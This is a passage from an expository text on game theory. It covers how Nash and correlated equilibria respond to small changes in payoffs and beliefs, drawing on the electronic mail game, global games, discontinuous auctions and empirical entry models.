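If there is no such move, every player's payoff is flat at $x^*$, and adding a small linear term to one player's payoff is enough to give that player a better choice. For example, if the payoff is $-(x - 1/2)^2$, adding $\varepsilon(x - 1/2)$ moves the best choice from $1/2$ to $1/2 + \varepsilon/2$. So for any equilibrium of a continuous game, an arbitrarily small payoff change can stop that exact profile from being an equilibrium.

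This is a much stricter test than asking whether an equilibrium is essential. In both examples the best choice moves by less than $\varepsilon$, so the new game still has an equilibrium nearby.

Finite games don't have this problem, even though their mixed strategies also form a continuum. A player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities. Its slopes are differences between the expected payoffs of actions, so a small change in payoffs changes the slopes only slightly.

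### Measuring distance by gradients

Lotidis and colleagues therefore compare the gradients of two games instead of their payoffs:

$$\operatorname{dist}(G, \tilde G) = \sup_x \lVert v(x) - \tilde v(x)\rVert,$$

where $v(x)$ lists all the players' gradients. In the example with payoff $x$, the exponential change has size 2 under this distance, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The tilt is still small.

They call an equilibrium strategically robust if it remains an equilibrium of every game within some positive gradient distance. They prove that $x^*$ is robust exactly when there is some $m > 0$ such that

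$$\langle v(x^*), z\rangle \le -m\lVert z\rVert \quad \text{for every direction } z \text{ in which the players can move from } x^*.$$

In other words, each player's payoff must fall at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction the player can move. Changing the gradients by less than $m$ then can't make any small move profitable. But if a player's payoff is flat in some available direction, an arbitrarily small change in the gradient can make a small move in that direction profitable.

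Robust equilibria can therefore occur only at corners of the action space. At an interior point a player can move in two opposite directions, and the payoff can't fall at a positive rate in both. The same is true along an edge. If a player chooses a point from a round disc, which has no corners, the game has no robust equilibrium. When the action sets are the mixed strategies of a finite game, the corners are the pure profiles and the robust equilibria are its strict equilibria.

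Many standard economic models have interior equilibria. Suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ and sell at a price of $1 - q_1 - q_2$. In equilibrium, each produces 1/3. If the first firm has a small cost $c$ per unit, the quantities become $(1-2c)/3$ and $(1+c)/3$. The equilibrium isn't robust, but it changes smoothly with $c$, which is enough for most forecasts. Lotidis and colleagues note that robust equilibria exist in almost all games of some important kinds, including certain traffic-routing games and quantity competition between firms with little or no influence over the price.

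### Learning to play a robust equilibrium

Robustness also matters when players learn by trial and error. Lotidis and colleagues study a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total $y_t$ of noisy estimates $\hat v_t$ of their payoff gradient, and chooses

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\,\{\langle y_t, x\rangle - h(x)\}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \gamma \hat v_t.$$

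The step size $\gamma$ is constant, and the function $h$, called the regulariser, keeps the players from reacting too abruptly.

Near a robust equilibrium, the gradients push every player towards the same corner on average. This push accumulates faster than the noise, so play converges to the equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as we like if it starts close enough and $\gamma$ is small enough. This holds for every regulariser in the family, even if players see only their own payoffs and estimate the gradients by trying slightly different actions. With an entropy regulariser and action sets defined by linear constraints, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

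If the noise never fades, play converges to any given interior equilibrium with probability zero, though it may stay near it. At a corner that isn't robust, whether play converges can depend on the regulariser. Lotidis and colleagues give an example with one player, who chooses $x$ from 0 to 1 and receives a payoff of $-\tfrac34 x^{4/3}$. The best choice is 0, but the payoff's slope there is zero. Play converges to 0 with probability 1 if $h(x) = -2\sqrt{x}$, and with probability 0 if $h(x) = x\log x$.

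### An auction in which upper hemicontinuity fails

If payoffs are continuous and the action sets are closed and bounded, the weak-inequality argument for upper hemicontinuity still works. It can fail when payoffs jump. Reny (2020) points out in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* that a firm's profit drops suddenly when its price rises above its cheapest competitor's, and that a bidder's payoff jumps when a losing bid becomes a winning one.

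Suppose a collector values a painting at \$10 and a dealer values it at \$6. Each knows both values and can bid any amount up to \$20. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions*, show that an auction like this has no pure equilibrium. If one bid is higher, the winner could bid slightly less and still win. If the bids tie below \$10, the collector gains by bidding slightly more. If they tie at \$10 or above, the dealer gains by bidding less and losing.

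Now suppose the auctioneer rounds the winner's payment up to a whole cent, which changes each payoff by less than a cent. The game then has a pure equilibrium in which the collector bids \$6.00 and the dealer bids \$5.995. The collector wins and gets 4. A lower bid that still beat the dealer's would cost the same \$6.00 after rounding, so the collector can't gain by changing bids. The dealer can't gain either, because winning would cost at least \$6.00.

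If the auctioneer rounds to smaller and smaller units, the payoffs converge to those of the original auction, and both equilibrium bids converge to \$6. But a pair of \$6 bids isn't an equilibrium of the original auction, so upper hemicontinuity fails. With those bids, the collector wins only half the time, for an expected payoff of 2, and could get almost 4 by bidding slightly more.

Finite approximations lead to the same limit. If bidders can only bid in whole cents, \$6.00 and \$5.99 form an equilibrium, and as the grid of allowed bids gets finer, both bids again converge to \$6. (The original auction does have a mixed equilibrium with the same winner and price. The collector bids \$6, and the dealer bids at most $b$ with probability $4/(10-b)$ for each $b$ from 0 to 6.)

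The problem is that the collector's payoff drops from 4 to 2 at the limit. Reny describes a condition that rules this out by requiring that whenever one player's payoff jumps down at a limit, another player's jumps up. The auction violates this condition because the tie lowers the collector's payoff by 2 but doesn't raise the dealer's, since the dealer would pay exactly what the painting is worth to them.

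In *Approximation results for discontinuous games with an application to equilibrium refinement*, Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2013) give a condition that holds exactly when limits of approximate equilibria, with errors that shrink to zero, are always equilibria of the original game. Suppose profiles from a sequence of approximating games converge to $x$ and their payoffs converge to $\gamma$. If $x$ isn't an equilibrium of the original game, the condition requires some player $i$ to have deviations in infinitely many of the approximating games that give at least a fixed amount more than $\gamma_i$. In the rounded auctions, $\gamma$ is (4, 0) and neither bidder has such deviations.

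### Changing the tie-breaking rule or the strategies

If ties went to the bidder with the higher value, a pair of \$6 bids would be an equilibrium. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) cites a 1990 theorem by Simon and Zame, which implies that when an auction where the bidders know each other's values has no mixed equilibrium, the tie-breaking rule is always the cause. The theorem covers a much wider class of games, and lets the analyst replace payoffs at the points where they jump with averages of limits of nearby payoffs.

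In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) object that tie-breaking rules are often an essential part of an auction, so changing them means analysing a different game. The new equilibria may also use actions that were clearly bad in the original game. Suppose a game has one player, who gets 1 for choosing $x = 1$ and 0 for any lower number. Since choices just below 1 all give 0, the method can lower the payoff at 1 to 0, which makes every choice an equilibrium.

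Khan and colleagues instead keep the payoffs and enlarge the set of mixed strategies. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, so the probability that a bid lies strictly between 6 and $6 + \delta$ must shrink to zero as $\delta$ does. They require additivity only for finitely many events at a time. The collector can then bid "just above 6", with probability 1 of being in each of these intervals and probability 0 of making any particular bid. If the dealer bids \$6, this strategy gives the collector a payoff of 4, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. They prove that with such strategies every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, and that the equilibrium correspondence is upper hemicontinuous. However, no ordinary random device could produce the collector's bid.

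### Does the choice of grid matter?

In some games, predictions from finite approximations depend on the grid. Dilmé (2023), in *Approximability of Infinite Games*, considers two players who each choose a number from 0 to 1. The player with the larger number gets 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets 1/2 if they tie. When both can choose 1, both do, and each gets 1/2. But if the first player's highest available number is 0.999 and the second's is 0.998, the first player always wins by choosing 0.999. Finer grids can preserve this advantage, so the actions converge to (1, 1) while the payoffs stay at (1, 0).

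Dilmé gives conditions under which the choice of grid doesn't affect the limits of approximate equilibria and shows that many auctions, pricing games and wars of attrition meet them. In the auction, the highest allowed bid is so costly that nobody wants to win with it, so it doesn't matter who can bid slightly more. The limits still may not be exact equilibria. Bich and Laraki find that in their auction, every pair of equal bids between the two bidders' values is a limit of approximate equilibria.

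Conversely, *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* (Dilmé, 2026) proves that every Nash equilibrium of a game with compact action sets and bounded, measurable payoffs is a limit of equilibria of finite games whose payoffs may differ slightly from the original ones. The proof draws a large random sample of actions from each player's equilibrium strategy. Playing the sampled actions with equal probability is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, and tiny adjustments to the payoffs make it exact.

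Without those adjustments, the result can fail even when payoffs are continuous. In Dilmé's example, the smallest positive action in a player's grid gives that player an unwanted profit unless the opponent's grid contains a smaller positive action. The two grids can't each contain a positive action smaller than the other's smallest, so at least one player always has this profit.

### When most games with jumps have essential equilibria

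Fort's theorem, which turns upper hemicontinuity into lower hemicontinuity at most games, also applies to some games with jumps. Carbonell-Nicolau uses it for games with compact, convex action sets that meet three conditions:

- If two of a player's actions each give at least a certain payoff, so does every action between them.
- The sum of the players' payoffs never drops suddenly at a limit.
- When the others' actions shift slightly, each player can keep almost the same payoff, if necessary by adjusting their own action in a well-behaved way.

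In most of these games, in the sense of Fort's theorem, all pure equilibria are essential when only payoff changes that keep the game within the class are considered. The auction for the painting is outside the class because the total payoff drops from 4 to 2 when both bid \$6. If both bidders valued the painting at \$10, a tie would leave the total unchanged and the auction would qualify. Carbonell-Nicolau proves a similar result for mixed equilibria, without the condition on intermediate actions but with a stronger version of the last condition.

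Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl (2018), in *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs*, also let the action sets change, which again requires a new distance. For the person who gets 1 for choosing $x = 1$ and 0 otherwise, removing all choices above 0.999 barely changes the set of actions but removes the only good one. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl therefore match the actions of the two games one to one, and call the games close if matched actions are close and give similar payoffs. The game without those choices is then far from the original, unless choosing 0.999 now gives a payoff of about 1.

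Under the same three conditions, Fort's theorem still applies, but it no longer guarantees that games with only essential equilibria are dense in the whole class. Getting density from the theorem requires a complete space, in which any sequence of games that get closer and closer together has a limit. Games with action sets $[0, 1/n]$ get closer together as $n$ grows, but they have no limit, since an interval can't be matched one to one with a single point. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl prove density within any complete part of the space.

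### Recommendations that reveal too much

In a finite game, any distribution close enough to a correlated equilibrium is an approximate correlated equilibrium. This fails with infinitely many actions, even when payoffs are continuous, if two distributions count as close when we can turn one into the other by moving probability a short distance. Stein (2018) explains why in *Error in Nash existence proof*.

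Stein's example has three actions, two of which always give the same payoffs. Here is a version with a continuum of actions. Two people each decide whether to go out or stay at home. Going out gives 2 if the other person also goes out and 0 otherwise. Staying at home gives 1. Anyone who stays at home also picks a thermostat setting from 0 to 1, which affects nobody's payoff.

A mediator tosses a separate fair coin for each person and recommends either going out or staying at home with the thermostat at 0. Whatever the recommendation, both options have an expected payoff of 1, so nobody gains by disobeying. Suppose instead that whenever the mediator tells only one of them to stay at home, the recommended setting is $\delta$ rather than 0. This moves half of the probability by a distance of $\delta$. But a person who hears "$\delta$" knows that the other is going out, and gains 1 by going out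 too. Each person hears it with probability 1/4, so the expected gain from this deviation is 1/4, however small $\delta$ is.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so one player's thermostat setting gives no information about what the other will do. Changing the setting slightly therefore creates no new incentive. Stein notes that when payoffs are continuous, the most a player can gain by deviating is a continuous function of the players' independent mixed strategies.

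For correlated distributions, the largest gain can drop suddenly at a limit, as it does here from 1/4 to 0 when $\delta$ reaches zero, but it can't jump up. So if a sequence of approximate correlated equilibria converges and the largest gain shrinks to zero along it, the limit is an exact correlated equilibrium. By the $2d$ bound, if the payoffs of a sequence of games converge, any limit of their exact correlated equilibria is a correlated equilibrium of the limit game, so upper hemicontinuity still holds. Proving that the gain can't jump up is much harder for correlated equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium.

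## Small uncertainty about payoffs

So far, an analyst could be wrong about the payoffs, but the players knew them. Players can also be slightly unsure of the payoffs and of what the other players know about them. A player's type is their private information, together with the beliefs it implies about the payoffs and the other players' types. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player does as well as possible given how the other players' types act.

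A strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium after any sufficiently small change in payoffs if the players know the new payoffs. But it can stop being one when the payoffs stay the same and are no longer quite common knowledge.

### A hundred messages

Suppose two people each decide whether to invest in a project. The payoffs below come from *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007), where the players decide whether to attack.

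| | Invest | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | $\theta$, $\theta$ | $\theta - 1$, 0 |
| Stay out | 0, $\theta - 1$ | 0, 0 |

If the other person invests with probability $q$, investing pays $\theta - 1 + q$ on average. When $\theta = 0.4$, investing is therefore worthwhile only if $q$ is at least 0.6. If it is common knowledge that $\theta = 0.4$, the game has two strict equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out. The first remains an equilibrium if each payoff changes by less than 0.2.

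*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can lead to very different play from common knowledge. In a version with the payoffs above, the project is good ($\theta = 0.4$) with probability 0.99 and bad ($\theta = -0.4$) with probability 0.01, and only the first player sees which. If it is good, the first player's computer automatically emails the second player's, which automatically confirms. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability 0.01, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent and received.

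When the project is good, the computers send 100 messages on average. Yet in equilibrium nobody ever invests.

If the project is bad, the first player stays out, because investing loses money whatever the other does. A second player who receives no message knows that either the project is bad, which has probability 0.01, or it is good and the first message got lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Given no message, the project is bad with probability 0.5025, and investing would lose about 0.5 on average even if the first player always invested in good projects. So the second player stays out too.

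If the first player has sent one message and received no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, again with probability 0.5025, and if it was, the second player stays out. The second player therefore invests with probability below 0.5, less than the required 0.6, so the first player stays out. The same reasoning applies to a second player who has received one message, then to a first player who has sent two, and so on. A player who has sent 50 messages knows that the project is good, knows that the other player knows it, and could continue this way through dozens of levels, but still stays out.

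### A threshold for noisy signals

The same equilibrium disappears if both players observe the payoffs with tiny errors. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, call this a global game. Suppose $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and each player sees $\theta$ plus an error. The errors are independent, continuously distributed, symmetric around zero and at most 0.01 in size.

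A player whose signal is $x$, away from the ends of the range, expects $\theta$ to be $x$ on average and thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower. Suppose both invest when their signals exceed some threshold $k$. A player whose signal is exactly $k$ expects the other to invest with probability 1/2, and must be indifferent:

$$k - 1 + \tfrac12 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \tfrac12.$$

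No other behaviour survives the repeated deletion of bad choices. A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing, so they stay out. Suppose we have shown that everyone with a signal below some $k < 1/2$ stays out. A player with signal $k$ then thinks the other stays out with probability at least 1/2, so their expected payoff from investing is at most $k - 1/2$, which is negative. The expected payoff is also negative for signals slightly above $k$, so we can keep raising $k$ until it reaches 1/2. The same argument works downwards from signals above 1, where investing is always better.

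If $\theta$ is 0.4, both players know that it lies between 0.38 and 0.42 and that they would both gain by investing together, but they stay out however small the errors are. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in two-by-two games, vanishing noise always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. In the coordination game with bonus $t$ for playing B, the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore (B, B) when $t$ is positive and (A, A) when it is negative.

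The errors also make the probability that each player invests rise continuously from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51. This doesn't produce a continuous selection of Nash equilibria, because for most $\theta$ in that range, these probabilities are not an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows $\theta$.

With more players or actions, the distribution of the errors can matter. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner study games where higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. They prove that only one strategy profile still survives as the errors shrink to zero, but which one may depend on the details of the errors' distribution.

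### Robustness to incomplete information

These examples show that some kinds of uncertainty eliminate an equilibrium. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) ask which equilibria survive every kind of uncertainty in which the payoffs are almost always the expected ones. For a small number $\varepsilon$, an $\varepsilon$-elaboration of a game $G$ is a game with the same players and actions in which, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, every player knows that their own payoffs are those of $G$. In the remaining cases the payoffs can be completely different. An equilibrium of $G$ is robust to incomplete information if, for every $\delta > 0$ and all small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-elaboration has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the overall probability of each action profile is within $\delta$ of its probability in the original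 equilibrium.

In the electronic mail game, both players know that $\theta = 0.4$ with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Replacing both the 1% chance of a bad project and the 1% chance of losing a message with any smaller positive number gives the same outcome, so the equilibrium in which both invest is not robust. The equilibrium in which both stay out is robust. Kajii and Morris prove that almost every two-by-two game has exactly one robust equilibrium, and that when the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the risk-dominant one.

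Games with more players may have no robust equilibrium, even if their only Nash equilibrium is strict. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players in a circle each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. A player who chooses Safe gets 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if the next player chooses the opposite side of the coin, −1 if the next player chooses the same side, and 0 if the next player chooses Safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for all three to choose Safe.

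But a player who thinks that the next player will choose Heads with probability above 5/8 does better with Tails than with Safe. Kajii and Morris construct an elaboration in which, with tiny probability, one player is certain to choose Heads and another Tails. Every other type puts probability at least 2/3 on the next player choosing one particular side, so each chooses the opposite side and nobody chooses Safe. As the tiny probability shrinks to zero, the six outcomes in which the three coins don't all match become equally likely. Each player then gets 1/3 on average, more than in the Nash equilibrium.

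This limit is a correlated equilibrium of the original game, with the players' private information taking the place of a mediator. More generally, suppose $M$ is the largest difference between two payoffs of any one player in a game $G$. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of an $\varepsilon$-elaboration, players who know that their payoffs are those of $G$ can't gain by deviating. The other cases have total probability at most $\varepsilon$, and in each, a deviation could gain at most $M$ under the payoffs of $G$. So the distribution of actions is an approximate correlated equilibrium of $G$, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon M$ by planning in advance how to deviate from the recommended actions.

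By upper hemicontinuity, any limit of such distributions as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero is an exact correlated equilibrium. If $G$ has only one correlated equilibrium, the distributions must all converge to it, so it is robust to small uncertainty about payoffs. Viossat showed that it also survives small changes in known payoffs.

Average behaviour converges, but individual types may behave quite differently. In matching pennies, Kajii and Morris describe an elaboration in which, with probability $\varepsilon$, one player is certain to choose Heads. Each player's best choice then depends on what they expect the other to choose, and every type plays either Heads or Tails for certain. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each of the four outcomes still has a probability between 0.246 and 0.254, close to the 1/4 in the Nash equilibrium.

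### When all the nearby equilibria are close

Kajii and Morris require each elaboration to have at least one equilibrium near the original. An elaboration could also have equilibria far away, and the analyst might not know which one the players will use. In *Strong Robustness to Incomplete Information and the Uniqueness of a Correlated Equilibrium* (2019), Einy, Haimanko and Lagziel call a Nash equilibrium strongly robust if every equilibrium of every sufficiently close elaboration is near it. They prove, under some continuity conditions on the payoffs, that a Nash equilibrium is strongly robust exactly when it is the game's only correlated equilibrium.

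The convergence argument above gives one direction for finite games. For the other direction, suppose the players privately observe their recommendations from any correlated equilibrium of $G$, and the payoffs stay the same. This is an elaboration with $\varepsilon = 0$, and obeying the recommendations is one of its equilibria. So if the game has two correlated equilibria, no Nash equilibrium can be close to both.

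Chicken and the investment game at $\theta = 0.4$ therefore have no strongly robust equilibrium. But Einy and colleagues show that many economic models do, including contests in which players spend effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 1, and a player whose effort is $a_i$ wins with probability $a_i/(a_1+a_2)$ and pays $a_i$ whether they win or not. In the only Nash equilibrium, each chooses 1/4. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's condition shows that this is also the only correlated equilibrium. With a weight of 1 for each player, their sum is

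$$\Phi(a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{(2a_i - \tfrac12)^2}{1+4a_i}.$$

This is negative unless both efforts are already 1/4, as the condition requires, so the equilibrium is strongly robust.

*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) extends Kajii and Morris's test to games in which the players are already unsure of the payoffs. In one example, two players each choose between two actions. It is equally likely that they each get 1 for matching or that they each get 1 for mismatching, and they get 0 otherwise. Neither player knows which rule applies, so every pair of strategies gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2 and is an equilibrium.

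But in a nearby game with information like that in the electronic mail game, the players almost always coordinate correctly. The payoffs reward matching actions when a number $n$ is odd and mismatching actions when it is even, except in a rare starting case, $n = 0$, which has different payoffs. The first player can't distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and the second can't distinguish 0 from 1 or 2 from 3. In the only equilibrium, both players alternate between their actions as $n$ rises, but they switch at different points, so they match when $n$ is odd and mismatch when it is even. Each gets a payoff of almost 1, even though neither learns much about whether matching or mismatching is rewarded.

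In the original game, no equilibrium with independent strategies is close to this behaviour, so none is robust. Morris and Ui prove that the correlated outcome is robust and that, more generally, so are the sets of outcomes that maximise the expected value of a potential function.

### Any rationalizable action can become the only one

An action is rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of actions that are not best responses to any belief about the opponents' remaining actions. Both actions are rationalizable in the investment game at $\theta = 0.4$. Both are also rationalizable in matching pennies, because Heads is the best response to one of the opponent's actions and Tails to the other.

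Weinstein and Yildiz assume that each action is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. They treat two types of a player as close if their beliefs about the payoffs, about the other players' beliefs about the payoffs, and so on, are nearly the same up to some high level. They prove that if an action is rationalizable for a type in a finite model, then there are types arbitrarily close to that type for which the action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only one after any sufficiently small further change in beliefs.

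Suppose there are two players, and an action $a$ is the unique best response to some belief about the payoffs and the opponent's action. We replace each opponent action $b$ in this belief with an opponent who is certain that $b$ is dominant. The player's belief about the payoffs hasn't changed, but each possible opponent would now certainly play the corresponding $b$, so $a$ is the only reasonable choice. Repeating the construction preserves more levels of the original beliefs and moves the changes to higher levels.

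The electronic mail game shows how this can make staying out the only rationalizable action when $\theta = 0.4$. Weinstein and Yildiz make investing the only rationalizable action instead by changing the other possible value of $\theta$ from −0.4 to 1.2, where investing is dominant. They give the two values equal probabilities and let each message get lost with probability 1/2. A second player who hears nothing puts probability 2/3 on $\theta = 1.2$, and so invests. A first player who gets no reply to one message puts probability 2/3 on the message having been lost, in which case the second player invests. This is more than the 0.6 needed to make investing worthwhile, so the first player invests too. The same reasoning applies at each later step. After enough messages, a player has the same beliefs, up to as high a level as we like, as someone in the game where $\theta = 0.4$ is common knowledge,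 but investing is the player's only rationalizable action.

If an analyst can't tell the original type from the nearby types, the only safe predictions are those that hold for every rationalizable action of the original type. Adding a rule to exclude some of these actions, such as assuming that players choose the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, doesn't make more predictions safe, because the rule still has to select the only rationalizable action for each of the nearby types. When the original type has several rationalizable actions, it lies on a border between regions with different unique predictions, as the thief and guard game does at $d = 0$.

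### Which beliefs count as nearby?

In the investment game, Kajii and Morris find that staying out is robust at $\theta = 0.4$, while Weinstein and Yildiz can make investing the only possible action. These results are compatible because Kajii and Morris require the original game's payoffs to have a high probability before anyone receives any information, while Weinstein and Yildiz look only at what players believe afterwards.

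In the altered electronic mail game, investing spreads only if a player who gets no reply believes with probability at least 0.6 that the earlier of the two messages was lost. The probability that a given message is the one lost must therefore be at most two-thirds of the probability for the message before it. Summing these probabilities shows that the second player must fail to learn that $\theta = 0.4$ with probability at least 1/3, however we choose the starting case. In the version with equal probabilities, the second player fails to learn this with probability 3/4. Staying out can spread from a much rarer starting case because it requires a probability of only 0.4.

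Weinstein and Yildiz give another example, based on Morris and Shin (2000), that reverses the choice in a global game. Both players see a public forecast $y$ of $\theta$ as well as their own private signals. The private signals are far more accurate, but the forecast also helps each player predict what the other will do. If the private errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and the forecast's errors have variance $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, then as $s$ shrinks to zero, the threshold for investing approaches the solution of

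$$k = \Phi_N\bigl(\sqrt{\pi}\,(k-y)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the standard normal distribution function. A forecast of 1/2 gives the usual threshold of 1/2, but a forecast of 1 lowers it to about 0.045. Players whose signals are close to 0.4 then invest. However, such signals are extremely unlikely after that forecast. If $s = 0.0001$, the forecast would have to be wrong by about 95 standard deviations.

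Weinstein and Yildiz answer that in many real situations, there was no earlier stage at which the players agreed on the probabilities. The players have only their current beliefs, and an analyst can observe at most finitely many levels of them. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that Kajii and Morris's approach is important when the analyst has specific knowledge of such a stage.

Strict equilibria survive small changes in a game if closeness is defined more strictly. Monderer and Samet introduced the concept of common $p$-belief in 1989. An event is common $p$-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least $p$, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone does, and so on. At a strict equilibrium, each player's action remains the best choice if the others are sufficiently likely to play their equilibrium actions. As Kajii and Morris explain in the survey *Refinements and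 Higher Order Beliefs* (1997), every strict equilibrium therefore survives if it is very likely that the expected payoffs are common $p$-belief, with $p$ close to 1. At $\theta = 0.4$, $p = 0.6$ is enough for both players to invest. In the electronic mail game, it is never common 0.6-belief that $\theta = 0.4$, however many messages arrive.

Staying out requires only $p = 0.4$, which is low enough for a result of Kajii and Morris to apply. They prove that if the players' required probabilities add up to less than 1, any sufficiently likely event is also likely to be common $p$-belief. For two players with $p = 0.4$, the probability that an event is not common $p$-belief is at most three times the probability that it doesn't happen. If there is a 0.98 probability that both players know $\theta = 0.4$, there is an equilibrium in which both stay out at least 94% of the time, whatever form their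 information takes.

*Lower Hemicontinuity of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence* (Engl 1995) shows that if the players' shared prior probabilities converge uniformly over all events, every equilibrium of the limit game, strict or not, has approximate equilibria of the nearby games with almost the same expected payoffs. As in the theorem of Jackson and colleagues, rare types may make large mistakes. This allows investment in an approximate equilibrium of the original electronic mail game. Suppose the first player invests whenever the project is good and the second always invests. A second player who receives no message would gain about 0.5 by staying out, but this happens only 2% of the time, so the average gain is about 0.01.

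*Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change* (2012) proves that when players in a zero-sum game have private information, the value of the game changes at most in proportion to the change in the prior probabilities.

### Limiting what players can doubt

Another objection to Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem, made by Penta (2013), is that the richness assumption often makes the test unnecessarily demanding, because it relaxes every common knowledge assumption about payoffs at once. Suppose it is common knowledge that $\theta$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, though the players may be unsure of its exact value. Each player then does better to invest if the other is certain to invest, and to stay out if the other is certain to stay out. Both players investing and both staying out are therefore equilibria whatever the players believe about $\theta$ within that range, since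 no type has a dominant action from which the opposite choice could spread.

Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, drops the richness assumption for games played in stages and finds that some refinements of rationalizability survive small changes in beliefs. One such refinement requires players who see an unexpected move to keep assuming that their opponents are rational for as long as the moves allow it. Wang also discusses work by Heifetz and Kets (2018) and Germano and colleagues (2020), who let players have slight doubts about each other's reasoning or rationality, which also makes it possible to narrow down the rationalizable actions without losing robustness.

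Some doubts can lead to a sharper prediction than common knowledge does. Wang considers two players who move at the same time but may be unsure whether one of them can see the other's action before choosing. Suppose it is common knowledge in chicken that the row player can't see the column player's choice, but not that the column player can't see the row player's. If the column player did see the row player's choice, the row player would drive straight and the column player would swerve. Wang proves that, in games like this, the outcome that is best for a player who moves first is the sharpest prediction that survives small changes in beliefs. In chicken, this prediction is (Bottom, Left), with payoffs 7 and 2, even if both players are almost certain that neither can see the other's choice.

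## Predicting behaviour from estimated payoffs and noisy choices

Economists often estimate a game's payoffs from past behaviour. To predict the effect of a change, such as a competitor closing, they then compute the equilibria of the changed game. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, Kline and Tamer (2024) study when such predictions become accurate as data accumulate, given that a tiny change in payoffs can make an equilibrium disappear.

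In their main example, two firms each decide whether to enter a market. Write $a_i = 1$ if firm $i$ enters and $a_i = 0$ if it stays out. Its profit is

$$u_i = a_i\,(x_i\beta + \Delta a_{-i} + \epsilon_i).$$

The analyst observes $x_i$, which might be the size of the market. The firms also know $\epsilon_i$, but the analyst doesn't. The analyst uses data from many markets to estimate $\beta$, the loss from competition $\Delta$, and how $\epsilon_i$ varies across markets.

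Suppose each of two firms would make a profit if it entered a market alone but a small loss if both entered. The game has two pure equilibria, in which only one firm enters, and one mixed equilibrium. If the small loss becomes a small profit, the only equilibrium is for both to enter, so the lowest predicted number of entrants jumps from 1 to 2.

Kline and Tamer's main condition is that the payoffs at which equilibria can vanish have probability zero for every possible parameter value. In finite games these payoffs have measure zero, so the condition holds if the unobserved part of profits has a smooth distribution across markets. A small error in $\beta$ then makes equilibria wrongly appear or vanish in only a few markets, and the average prediction barely changes.

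For example, suppose a thief and a guard play their game in each of many towns, and the shed's value $d$ varies uniformly between towns, within 0.1 of some average. If the average rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the guards' average payoff in equilibrium falls from 0.775 to 0.725. If $d$ were the same in every town, the payoff would fall from 1 to 0.5. If $d$ were exactly zero everywhere, the prediction might never settle, however much data we collected, because the predicted payoff is 1 if the estimate of $d$ is just below zero and 0.5 if it is just above.

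Even when the condition holds, the prediction is usually a range, because a game can have several equilibria and the data may fit several parameter values. Kline and Tamer prove that the estimated range approaches the correct one if the parameter estimates do too. They recommend correlated equilibrium because linear programming can find the ends of the range and the set of correlated equilibria already includes every lottery over Nash equilibria. Their theorem also requires every game to have a solution, so it doesn't cover pure equilibrium in games like the thief's, which have none.

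They apply the method to small and medium-sized US air routes in late 2023, treating low-cost carriers as one player and all other airlines as the other. With nothing changed, the model predicts that between 6.2% and 25.9% of routes have no service; the true figure was 16.1%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range only to 5.4–26.1%, so more data of the same kind would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Without the other airlines, the range would be 23.6–64.0%, so more routes would lack service than now. Without the low-cost carriers, it would be 9.3–34.7%, so it is unclear whether service would get worse.

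### Letting players make mistakes

Averaging over many markets doesn't help an analyst who wants to predict play in one game. Another approach is to assume that players respond gradually to payoffs. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, players choose better actions more often but not always, and they correctly anticipate how often the others make mistakes. In the logit version, player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

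$$s_i(a_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a_i,\, s_{-i})}}{\sum_{b_i} e^{\lambda u_i(b_i,\, s_{-i})}}.$$

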